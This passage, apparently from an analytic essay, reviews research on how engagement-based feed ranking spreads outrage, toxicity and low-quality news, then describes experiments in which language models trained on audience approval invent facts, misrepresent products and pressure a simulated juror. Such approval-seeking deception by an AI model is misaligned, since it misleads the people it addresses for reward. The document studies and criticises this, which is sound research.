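
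Limits in the data make the failures less damaging. The Women's March set was so small that its results are compatible with anything from a 23 per cent decrease to a 38 per cent increase. The election set contained only tweets with more than 1,000 retweets, so it can't be used to identify what separates tweets that spread from those that don't. The success of XYZ is a bigger problem, because it means that a statistically significant result in a huge dataset is weak evidence for a theory of why people share.

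Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, answered with a preregistered replication on 849,266 tweets, which found an increase of 15 per cent per word. They also pooled 27 studies from five laboratories, with 4.8 million observations, and found an increase of 12 per cent (confidence interval 6 to 19 per cent). They found further support for the effect when they measured moral emotion with a language model instead of dictionaries, which are unreliable. Burton and colleagues found that the dictionaries matched human judgements of moral language well in #MeToo tweets but hardly better than chance in a collection of hate speech.

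The association between moral-emotional language and sharing is probably real on average, smaller than the first estimate, and absent or reversed for some topics. Pooling more correlations doesn't establish what causes it. To test causation, Brady and Van Bavel ran five experiments with 2,498 people and found that adding moral-emotional expressions to political messages made people more willing to share them. This is good evidence that wording matters, though only for what people intend to share.

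### Posts about political opponents

In related work, researchers have studied whom posts are about. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021), Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden analysed nearly 3 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news organisations and members of Congress. They counted negative emotional words and words that refer to the other political side.

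Hedrih (2025), in *Hostility towards outsiders motivates engagement on social media*, reports that for news organisations, each word about the other side was associated with a 35 to 57 per cent increase in sharing. Each negative emotional word was associated with an increase of only 5 to 8 per cent, and on Facebook such words were associated with less sharing for conservative outlets. The increases were larger for members of Congress, at 65 to 180 per cent per word about the other side and 12 to 45 per cent per negative emotional word.

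These effects are much larger than those for moral-emotional words, but the word count doesn't measure hostility. It would include a senator's post thanking the other party for supporting a bill. The evidence of hostility comes from readers' reactions. Posts about opponents attracted more "angry" and "haha" reactions, while politicians' posts about their own side attracted more "love". Politicians may also mention their opponents most during fights that everybody is already following, in which case the event would explain part of the increase, rather than the wording.

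The effect of ranking is harder to ignore here than in the early Twitter data. Facebook had announced that it would give more weight to reactions and comments, and posts about opponents drew especially many of both. The final count therefore reflects both readers' taste and the ranking formula, and we can't separate their effects from the count alone.

### Low-quality news on seven platforms

Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, compared platforms that rank posts in different ways. They analysed 10,966,502 posts that linked to news sites, collected from X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn, nearly all from January 2024. They measured quality by reliability ratings of 11,520 websites that other researchers had built from the judgements of fact-checkers, journalists and academics, and engagement by likes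 plus reshares.

One study of how the quality of a linked site relates to likes compared each user's posts only with that user's other posts. Someone with a million followers gets more likes than someone with fifty, whatever either of them posts. But if the same person links to Reuters in one post and a conspiracy site in another, the difference in likes can't come from fame or a talent for writing catchy posts. The drawback is that people who always link to sites of similar quality contribute almost nothing to the estimate.

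On all seven platforms, a given user's links to lower-quality sites received more engagement than their links to higher-quality ones. Across the platforms together, links to the worst sites got roughly 7 per cent more likes and reshares than links to the best. This small gap seems to come mainly from low engagement with a few prominent newspapers and agencies, including the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and Reuters, rather than from unusual success among the worst sites. Paywalls don't explain it, but perhaps readers have often already seen the big outlets' stories.

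Mosleh and colleagues found that news did better on platforms where most of the news shared its political slant. Conservative news did better on Truth Social and Gab, for example, and liberal news did better on Bluesky and Mastodon. They found no overall advantage for either side. A researcher who had studied only one platform could have wrongly concluded that conservative news, or liberal news, depending on the platform, does better on social media in general.

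Mastodon is the most informative case for the analogy because it shows posts in chronological order. Low-quality news had a particularly strong advantage there, so ranking posts by engagement can't be the whole cause. Mosleh and colleagues think users' preferences may be enough to produce the pattern. The only data on views came from X, where a user's lower-quality links also got more views. This relationship was only a fifth as strong as the one with engagement, so greater exposure can't fully explain the extra engagement. X's software may have held such posts back, or the people who like them may have fewer followers.

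People still posted far more links to high-quality news sites than to low-quality ones, and the high-quality sites collected far more engagement in total. If people chose links purely to maximise likes, the 7 per cent advantage of low-quality sites should gradually erode that lead. Evidently many people choose links for other reasons, such as trusting the source, which works against the selection that engagement would otherwise produce.

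The results may not carry over to the most popular platforms. Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok are missing from the sample because researchers could not get the necessary records of individual users. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) cites evidence that political separation is stronger on Facebook than on Reddit, so there is little reason to assume that the missing platforms resemble the ones studied.

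### Popularity without selection

All these studies try to explain popularity by some quality of the popular posts, whereas a neutral model tries to explain it without one. *Competition among memes in a world with limited attention* (Weng, Flammini and colleagues, 2012) simulates people on a social network who pass on memes they have recently seen and occasionally introduce new ones. Every meme is equally attractive, but people can pay attention to only some of what they receive. A few memes still become hugely popular while most disappear, much as hashtags do on Twitter. Limited attention and the structure of the network are enough to produce this inequality.

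Random copying works in a similar way even without a network. Suppose 1,000 people each use one catchphrase, and in every round each person copies someone chosen at random from the previous round. A phrase with a 10 per cent share will on average keep that share in the next round, but chance will typically move it up or down by about one percentage point. These movements accumulate, and if nobody invents a new phrase, one phrase eventually replaces all the others. Biologists call this process drift. Under drift, the covariance between copying rate and any trait in the Price equation is zero on average, though seldom exactly zero in a particular round.

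Drift and selection both produce a few very popular phrases and many failures, so a list of the most popular phrases can't distinguish them, but records over time can. Suppose that a phrase has a 10 per cent share and people are 5 per cent more likely to copy it than any of its rivals. After one round its share should rise to about 10.4 per cent, a change that chance would easily hide. After 20 rounds it should reach about 23 per cent. Drift alone would typically move it only about four points in that time, so the advantage should be visible.

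A variant's rising share doesn't show which trait caused the rise. To find out, researchers need many variants, and they need to choose the trait before they see which variants won, because they can always find something the winners have in common. They also need to allow for outside events, such as an earthquake that makes a hashtag about it rise. Records of who saw each variant would help to separate the effects of people's choices from those of the software. Watching the same variants compete in several separate populations would also help, because selection should favour the same ones repeatedly, while drift should produce different winners, as luck partly did in the artificial music market.

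Drift and selection can also operate on the same material. *Information evolution in social networks* (Adamic, Lento and colleagues, 2016) followed thousands of memes that Facebook users copied and altered. The popularity of the versions fitted a standard random model in which versions multiply and mutate but none has an advantage, so the popularity figures alone gave no sign of selection. Yet some pieces of text made the memes that contained them more likely to spread, and the same pieces turned up in otherwise unrelated memes.

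A trait that raises sharing by 7 or 12 per cent can matter across millions of posts, even if other causes explain nearly all the variation between individual posts.

### Sharing and value to the reader

The analogy with misalignment also requires that the traits that spread make posts worse for the people who read and share them. These studies measure the copying rate fairly well but hardly measure value. Vosoughi and colleagues recorded whether a story was true, and Mosleh and colleagues recorded how reliable its publisher was. The studies of moral emotion and political opponents counted words related to those subjects.

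Truth is the best of these substitutes, but it doesn't measure harm directly. A false story about a giant catfish may do no harm, while accurate reports of a very rare crime may persuade thousands of parents to keep their children indoors. A publisher's rating is even less direct, because a single article can be more or less accurate than the rating suggests. Moral emotion could accompany either harm or benefit. People who live downstream of a factory may need to read an angry post about it poisoning the river, and a post that criticises a political opponent may be just as useful if the opponent has taken bribes.

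Engagement also does not measure what readers got from a post. One person shares a warning because it is useful, another because it is frightening, and a third to mock it, and each adds one to the count. A post may also harm people who never saw it, such as the asylum seekers blamed in the Southport rumour.

To estimate the covariance that the strong form needs, researchers would have to ask a random sample of each post's viewers whether they were glad to have seen it. Ideally, they would ask again some days later, once readers knew whether the story was true. They would then have to compare the answers with how widely each post had spread, and measure harm to everyone else separately.

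## Experiments that change how feeds are ranked

Platform records rarely include what readers thought of a post. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked readers directly. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who each installed a browser extension. The extension copied the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose for that person, while an overlay hid them so they could not be read early. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read both sets, shuffled together, and answered the same questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

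The chronological tweets show what people get from their own choices of whom to follow. Someone who follows many angry columnists will see a lot of anger in any order, and without this comparison researchers would blame the software for it. Asking readers whether they wanted the tweet tests another possibility, that they enjoy the angriest tweets most and are glad the software finds them.

### What Twitter's ranking added

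The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD). If the ratings followed a normal distribution, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68 per cent of the chronological tweets. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile towards the other political side (both by 0.24 SD). They left readers feeling angrier (0.27 SD) and worse about their political opponents (0.17 SD), though a little happier (0.12 SD). Among political tweets alone, the gap in expressed anger was 0.75 SD. The pattern was similar when Milli and colleagues had a language model, rather than the participants, judge the tweets.

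Overall, participants wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones (0.06 SD), but they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the chronological political ones (0.18 SD). Twitter's own experiments had already found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed, so the ranking increased engagement even though it showed people political tweets they wanted less.

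This is the most direct evidence for the weak form of the analogy, but it is mostly about politics. For tweets in general, the ranking seems to have benefited users slightly.

Milli and colleagues also constructed a hypothetical feed based on stated preference. They took the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from the roughly twenty that person had rated, breaking ties at random. This timeline was less angry, less partisan and happier than Twitter's. However, it was less partisan almost entirely because it left out tweets from the reader's opponents. It showed less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side.

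Stated preference is therefore also a proxy. It may track a reader's enjoyment well but be a poor measure of how well they understand people who vote differently. This problem may be fixable, because a variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets reduced hostility without narrowing the range of political views readers saw. The pool of tweets was also very small, and engagement ranking had picked half of it, so readers may have had few civil tweets from political opponents to choose from.

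The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and rating twenty tweets one by one takes more thought than scrolling. A later audit of X had similar results. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reports that the feed was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with users' self-reported values. It also reports that the ranking gives replies much more weight than likes, although replies make up less than 7 per cent of interactions.

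### Three feeds on Bluesky

Milli and colleagues could observe Twitter's ranking but not change it. Bluesky lets outsiders build their own feeds. William Brady, who led the studies of moral-emotional words, used this to run a randomised experiment around the 2024 US presidential election. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes the study, which appeared in *Nature* in 2026. For eight weeks, 2,000 Democrats and Republicans each used one of three feeds. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, to imitate X and Meta. Another showed posts in chronological order. The third, which the researchers called "diversified extremity", gave less prominence to people who post a lot.

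The engagement feed contained roughly 37 per cent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80 per cent more after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), another account from the same university, gives 57.3 per cent for political posts after the election, so the higher figure may apply only to outrage. The researchers wrote the ranking rule themselves and assigned it at random, so the experiment provides unusually clean evidence that engagement ranking amplifies moral outrage and political content.

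The engagement feed had no significant effect on what participants posted, liked or shared. According to Kellogg Insight, hardly anyone in the study engaged with the outraged or toxic posts, and small groups of users produced most of the activity around them. A post could therefore rank highly in the feeds of people who would never have engaged with it, because other people had. This failure differs from the one in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, where each user's own impulses mislead the platform.

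The feeds did affect what people believed about one another. Those with the engagement feed overestimated how much their network disliked the other party. They also misjudged how their network felt about toxic posts, though the two university accounts differ on the direction of the error. According to Kellogg Insight, they underestimated other users' tolerance of toxic posts. Brady suggests that toxic posts attract so many objections that readers conclude nobody approves of them.

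*Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning*, an earlier set of four studies with simulated feeds, found that its 7,295 participants overestimated how normal it was to post moral and emotional political content when their feeds contained too much of it. This overestimation was linked to stronger intentions to post such content, which led researchers to expect that engagement ranking would also change behaviour. On Bluesky, engagement ranking distorted people's perceptions but did not change their behaviour for at least eight weeks.

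After the election, people with the diversified feed enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed, which counts against the view that users need outrage to stay interested. The reason the feed was calmer is less clear. Northwestern University states that the ranking rule directly lowered the chance of showing toxic posts, but Kellogg Insight states that it only reduced the visibility of the loudest accounts and did not judge content. If the first description is right, some of the drop in toxicity was a direct result of how the rule was designed. Bluesky's users also lean left, so the results might differ elsewhere.

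### Hiding toxic posts

Hiding posts is cruder than reordering them, but it shows how much engagement depends on a particular kind of content. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube to install a desktop browser extension. For six weeks, it hid text from a randomly chosen group if a classifier predicted that more than about 30 per cent of people would call the text toxic. (One of the researchers later gave the threshold as 20 per cent in a ProMarket article.) The extension hid 7 per cent of the posts, comments and replies, which cut the average toxicity score by 73 per cent.

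An index of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations. People spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, about 9 per cent less, and saw 27 per cent fewer advertisements there. But they spent 1.8 more minutes a day on related websites where the extension hid nothing, mostly other social media. A platform that cleans up its feed while its rivals don't may therefore lose users' time to them.

The participants' own posts and comments also became less toxic, by 30 per cent on Facebook and 25 per cent on Twitter, although the extension never hid anything they wrote. This is some of the best field evidence that people reproduce the style of what they read, but the Bluesky experiment found no comparable effect. The difference may come from the size of the intervention, since hiding immediately removed nearly three quarters of the toxicity that participants saw. It may also come from the participants,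 who were heavy desktop users recruited mostly through advertisements on Twitter.

Lower engagement does not show whether people were worse off, so Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a second experiment, in which 4,120 people saw posts of varying toxicity. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. Participants also said how much they would need to be paid to read similar posts in future. There were signs that they wanted more money to read a hateful post than a neutral one, but swearing made no clear difference, and they found the post with swearing more entertaining than the clean version. The evidence on welfare is thin, and the abstract of the May 2026 revision no longer mentions it. The abstract still reports that toxicity makes people curious and that platforms face a trade-off.

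Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024), in *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*, work out when such a trade-off would put a platform's interests in conflict with its users'. A platform funded by advertising can profit from content that harms users if that content goes along with more time spent on the platform. If users pay a subscription instead, harmful content reduces what they are willing to pay, so the incentive disappears unless people use the platform mainly because everyone else does.

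One experiment makes it hard to treat toxicity as a simple measure of harm. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks in a study of 664 people. Symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 SD, and the share of people with symptoms at or above the "moderate" threshold rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding random harmless posts had no such effect, so the worsening was not caused simply by removing posts from the feed.

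Loneliness also rose, by 0.34 SD, and the researchers think this explains much of the result. The damage was greater among people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, and close to zero among those who mainly used Reddit, which is organised more around topics than friends. People may be better off reading a relative's angry posts than wondering why that relative has gone quiet.

This is one surprising result from a fairly small sample, and it concerns readers, not the people whom toxic posts attack. But the experiment was randomised and had a sensible comparison group, so anyone who uses the number of toxic posts in a feed to measure harm to its readers has to explain this result.

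### Switching the algorithm on and off

The best-known null results come from the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta to change the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users. *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main one. Replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists related experiments at Meta that reduced reshared posts, posts from like-minded sources and political advertisements, also without shifting political attitudes.

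*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* criticises the main experiment, the Meta study, for not taking into account temporary emergency changes that Facebook made to its ranking after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. If the ranked feed contained unusually little misinformation that winter, comparing it with a chronological feed would understate how much misinformation it promotes in a normal month. The criticism is less of a problem for the finding about attitudes.

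The larger problem is that every participant had already spent years with the ranked feed. Gauthier and colleagues got around this in the summer of 2023 by studying X, where users could choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, and 24 per cent of their 4,965 participants were already using the chronological one. They randomly assigned everyone to one feed or the other for about seven weeks. This switched the algorithm off for some people, as at Meta, and on for others.

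Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 SD and moved political opinions to the right. On an index that combined all the questions about policy and current events, people who switched were 0.12 SD more conservative than those who stayed on the chronological feed. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Affective polarisation (dislike of the other party's supporters), party loyalty and wellbeing did not change.

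Switching the algorithm off changed none of these political outcomes. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the accounts people followed. Those who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative political activists. In a smaller group whose feeds the researchers could inspect, the share of posts from conservative accounts was then about 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feed too. Once people follow an account, they keep seeing its posts whichever feed they use.

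If this is right, the null results from Meta show only that a few months without the ranking don't undo its earlier effects. Chronological feeds would also be a flawed baseline, because the ranking has already influenced which accounts appear in them, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge about their own comparison. The explanation is uncertain. People who had actively chosen a chronological feed differed from the rest in age, education and how much news they read. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but the groups may also have differed in ways that nobody measured.

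The shift in opinion is not enough to establish misalignment, because becoming more conservative does not make a reader worse off, and people who follow an activist have chosen to. It is also unclear from the experiment whether ranking by engagement caused the shift. Posts in X's feed had nearly six times as many likes as those in a chronological feed, so it clearly favoured popular posts, but Gauthier and colleagues warn that a feed's effects may also depend on its owner's preferences. Their results do show that a feed can change people's political views without their having asked for that, and without making them like their opponents any less.

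### Ranking by something else

If the problem is the proxy, a better proxy should help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested this on X in the summer of 2024, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which *Science* published the following year. Their browser extension sent each post to a language model, which checked it for eight warning signs, such as support for undemocratic practices, hatred of the other party or opposition to working with it. The extension moved political posts with at least four of these signs far down the feed for one group and inserted extra posts of this kind for another.

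The experiment lasted ten days, the first three without any changes, and 1,256 people completed it. Afterwards they rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. People who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 points warmer than their control group, and people who had seen more were 2.48 points colder. Both estimates are only just distinguishable from zero. While people were scrolling, anger also fell by about 5 points out of 100 in the first group and rose by about 5 in the second, but this effect had faded by the final survey.

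Exposure to hostile posts fell by 91 per cent in one group and rose by 23 per cent in the other, yet feelings changed by about the same amount in both. Perhaps the first few extra hostile posts cause most of the harm, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. Political posts got more engagement than non-political ones, but hostile political posts got no more than other political posts. This suggests that ranking could spread hostility without favouring it directly. The software would promote political posts because people react to them, and about a third of the political posts in these feeds were hostile.

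Stray and colleagues tested a wider range of rules for much longer. They held a competition for ranking rules, chose three entries, added two of their own, and ran them on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. The experiment included 9,386 people and took place between September 2024 and February 2025. The table shows what each rule did and how it affected an index of affective polarisation.

| Rule | What it did | Polarisation | Time on X |
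|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | No clear effect | Up |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 SD | Up |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives take unexpected positions | No clear effect | Up |
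| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | No clear effect | Down |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible and politically varied sources | −0.044 SD | Up |

Across all five rules, polarisation fell by 0.027 SD. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees out of 100, partly because they cooled towards their own. Stray and colleagues compare this with the long-run trend in the United States, where the gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year. The effect would undo roughly two and a half years of that growth, though it is tiny for any individual. The researchers found no effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news, empathy with opponents or support for political violence.

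With the new ranking, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. These results bear on the argument in *Constructing Goodhart* that most real systems have already made every improvement that requires no trade-off. If X's ranking was meant to keep people there longer, a group of academics improved on it with a browser extension while also making users slightly less hostile. Facebook seems closer to having no such improvements left, and its users also spent less time there when the earlier experiment hid toxic posts.

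An index of the quality of users' recent experiences on social media fell by 0.038 SD. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes caused most of the decline. Stray and colleagues suspect that bad news is upsetting, that people dislike having their preconceptions challenged, or that the inserted posts displaced ones from accounts users cared about. The rule that combined bridging with less toxicity reduced polarisation without a clear loss of enjoyment. Add News reduced polarisation just as much, but people enjoyed it less, so a platform that ranked purely by satisfaction surveys would reject it.

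The same conflict appears in a small laboratory experiment. Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2026), in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, first had 500 Americans, half of them liberal and half conservative, vote up, vote down or ignore 72 short arguments on six topics. Another 1,000 people then stated their beliefs on those topics, read feeds of three posts, and stated their beliefs again. University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* lists the five ways in which the researchers chose the posts:

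- at random
- by total engagement of any kind
- by approval from the reader's own political side (personalised engagement)
- by approval from both sides (bridging)
- by how much a post was likely to improve the accuracy of the group's beliefs (intelligence-based ranking)

Readers liked the personalised engagement feed and found it insightful, but it left them with more polarised and less accurate beliefs than any of the other four feeds. It was based on deliberate votes of approval rather than reflexive reactions. Replacing clicks with considered judgements would therefore not necessarily solve the problem, since people also approve of misleading arguments for conclusions they like. Milli and colleagues' stated-preference timeline, which dropped tweets from the opposing political side, had a similar weakness.

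Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) reports partial support for both alternatives, bridging and intelligence-based ranking, with effects that varied widely by topic. Intelligence-based ranking worked best on questions with a factual answer, which makes sense, because someone has to know the answer to tell which posts bring people closer to it. It is hard to see how a platform would apply it to a debate about religion. Seeing three posts in an experiment is also very different from spending an evening on Facebook.

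These studies give reasonable support to the weak form as a claim about particular targets. But "what users want" covers several things that can diverge: enjoying a feed, approving of its posts, holding accurate beliefs, getting on with one's neighbours and not being lonely. No ranking rule in these experiments improved all of them.

### Creators, networks and years

Each experiment changed the feeds of only a small fraction of a platform's users. A change that affects 1,400 users of a browser extension gives writers no reason to write differently, so the treatment and control groups both read posts from writers who had spent years learning what engagement ranking rewards. If ranking has made those writers angrier over time, the extra anger appears in both the chronological and the engagement-ranked timelines, and Milli and colleagues' comparison would miss that part of ranking's effect.

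Stray and colleagues expect their rules to work better if a whole platform adopted them, since politicians and journalists would then have a reason to write more constructively. But adoption could also lead writers to game the new rules, all of which are proxies that nobody has yet tried to cheat. Their classifiers rewarded signs of compassion and curiosity when no writer knew about the reward. Once it became known, spammers would presumably learn to open with a touching personal story and a thoughtful question. This is Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial Goodhart effect, and an experiment that creators don't know about cannot detect it.

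Effects that pass from user to user are also missing. In the experiment on toxic posts, people's own toxicity fell by up to 0.4 per cent for each 1 per cent reduction in what they saw. Suppose that this holds for everyone, in proportion, and that users see only one another's posts. If a filter lets through a fraction $h$ of toxic content, and $b$ is the strength of the imitation, then exposure settles at a fraction $e$ of its old level, where

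$$e = h\,[1 - b(1 - e)], \qquad \text{so} \qquad e = \frac{h(1-b)}{1-hb}$$

With $b = 0.4$, a filter that removes a tenth of toxic content ($h = 0.9$) would eventually reduce exposure by about 16 per cent, but an experiment on scattered individuals would measure only a 10 per cent reduction. The 16 per cent estimate is optimistic, because professionals write much of what people read and are less likely to tone down their writing just because their own feeds are less toxic. If the Bluesky result is the better guide, $b$ is close to zero and the eventual reduction would also be about 10 per cent.

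Enough time is the hardest thing to provide in these experiments. Stray and colleagues argue that six months is long enough for users to settle down, because industry experience suggests that they adjust to a new ranking within about three. That may be true of users' habits, but it is weak evidence of how long a new style of political video takes to appear, succeed and attract imitators, or how long people take to forget the accounts that an old ranking led them to follow.

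The strong form is mostly a claim about those slower changes, so these experiments barely test it. A proper test would assign ranking rules to whole communities whose members mainly read each other's posts, and record for several years what they write. Salganik and colleagues did something similar on a small scale with eight separate music markets, but nobody could revise the 48 songs. A platform could run the test on language groups or local forums if it were willing to keep half of them for years on a rule that might earn it less money.

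## Simulations and training experiments with language models

A small language model can adapt to a new ranking rule much faster than human writers, who may take years. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win an audience's approval, and each training run took roughly an hour or two on a single processor.

Experiments like this combine memetic selection with the training of an optimised system. Messages compete for an audience's approval, much as cultural variants do, and the same approval trains the model that writes them, so the process is literally optimisation. Each message starts from a known source text, so researchers can check what the model has made up, which is seldom possible with a rumour. The main weakness is that the audience is usually another language model.

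### Training on an audience's approval

El and Zou, who took their title from Alexander's essay on Moloch, used two small, freely downloadable models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They gave each model three tasks: selling a product, campaigning for a candidate and posting about a news story. Each task started from a real text, such as an Amazon product description, and they instructed the model to stay faithful to it.

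For each text, the model wrote two competing messages, with some reasoning before each. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read both messages, commented on them and chose one. The message that most characters chose became a training example, along with its reasoning, and the researchers discarded the other. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the characters' comments.

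After training on 1,024 texts, each model competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new texts. A third model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for five kinds of harmful content. The table shows the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean the two versions tied.

| Task and measure | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: win rate after training | 50.5% | 55.9% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
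| Elections: win rate after training | 53.0% | 54.9% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Elections: populist language | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Social media: win rate after training | 57.5% | 52.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent of posts, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Llama's disinformation fell over the same training, from about 80 posts to 57, even though its posts also became more popular. The "7.5% engagement boost" reported alongside Qwen's rise in the abstract is the trained model's margin over 50 per cent in head-to-head contests, not a 7.5 per cent increase in likes.

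Training barely improved Qwen's sales performance, so its pitches are an odd example of trading honesty for sales. Misrepresentation rose by 40 per cent in relative terms, but that is only about four more pitches in 1,024, which could easily be chance. The abstract makes the trade-off look tidier than it was. For sales, it pairs Llama's gain under one training method with Llama's increase in misrepresentation under the other. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

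The checks for harm were also narrow. GPT-4o counted a message as disinformation if it contained any number not in the source. In one example, a trained model wrote that a bombing in Quetta had killed 80 people, when the article put the toll at at least 78. A false accusation without a number would have passed. "Populism" meant charged phrases such as "take back". About a quarter of the campaign statements contained such phrases before any training, and a voter might reasonably want to hear some of them.

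### How much of the effect is real

El and Zou repeated the whole experiment with an audience of demographic profiles that gave only age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city. Populist language rose again, by an average of 19 per cent, and so did misrepresentation, by an average of 18 per cent. Disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 6 per cent. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by 77 per cent with text feedback but fell by 12 per cent with the simpler method.

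These repeat runs also show how noisy the measurements are. Untrained Qwen invented figures in 1.66 per cent of its posts in the first set of experiments and 2.70 per cent in the second. Untrained Llama did so in 7.78 and 5.86 per cent. Gaps of one or two percentage points can therefore appear without any training. The standard deviations in the paper come from running the GPT-4o check three times, so they would not capture this variation. Qwen's original rise of three points is larger than the noise, but most of the other changes in the table are not.

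Misrepresentation and populist language rose in all eight combinations of model, training method and audience. This consistency is stronger evidence than the size of the increases, and it seems likely that training on approval increased both by a small amount.

The latest version of the paper, which El and Zou presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, keeps the main figures and adds a test with people, who compared 49 pairs of sales pitches by trained and untrained Llama. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 per cent, very close to its win rate with the simulated buyers. The result is less certain than the paper's p-value of 0.00016 implies, because the calculation treats the choices as independent when they came from only 38 people judging the same pitches. Still, it suggests that training Llama to appeal to GPT-4o-mini also makes its pitches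 more appealing to people.

These results don't show that the audience preferred the false claims. At a misrepresentation rate of 2.6 per cent, only one or two of the 49 trained pitches would have misrepresented the product, so nearly all of their extra appeal must have come from something else. Similarly, disinformation appeared in about 3 per cent more of Qwen's posts, too few to explain a win rate of 57.5 per cent even if every one of those posts had won. The false claims look like a by-product of learning to please the audience, which may not have cared about them.

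The simulated audience could not object either, because it saw only the two messages and not the source. Real customers can return a product sold as silicone if it turns out to be made of something else, and El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise inventions. *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls the use of a few simulated personas "a significant limitation". But the flattery that GPT-4o learned in 2025 suggests that real users don't always correct a model.

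### When the lie does pay

A later paper, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), trained models harder and found a much larger effect. It turned 1,221 criminal trials from London's Old Bailey into a game. A small model, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, plays the prosecutor and has a fixed list of evidence. A larger model plays the juror and reports its probability of convicting after each of three speeches. The prosecutor's reward is the change in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

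A stubborn juror started at a probability of 10 per cent. Untrained Qwen3-4B raised it by 49 percentage points, and after 100 steps of reinforcement learning the model raised it by 86, close to the maximum of 90. The number of facts the model invented rose from about one per trial to more than six. In a case about a man who shot a neighbour during a ghost scare in Hammersmith, one invented claim was that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night. The trained models also invented more when they sold houses or gave nutrition advice, although their training had not included these tasks.

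Wei and colleagues then correlated each of 42 tactics with the juror's final belief across 8,800 transcripts, adjusting for the strength of each case and how they had set up the model. This comes close to measuring the covariance in the Price equation, with tactics as the variants and persuasion in place of copying. Misrepresentation, false information and pressure on the juror had some of the strongest positive correlations, but so did logical argument. The reward did not depend on whether a tactic was honest, so training could settle on whatever worked and was easy to find.

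(Correlations of this kind can mislead. A prosecutor may invent more facts in trials that are already going well.)

Some of the false claims were not deliberate. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether their own false claims were true, models from later in training made more mistakes, and more still when they had to answer in the role of prosecutor. Wei and colleagues also taught models to detect their own inventions. The models learned to do this almost perfectly but used about as many misaligned tactics as before.

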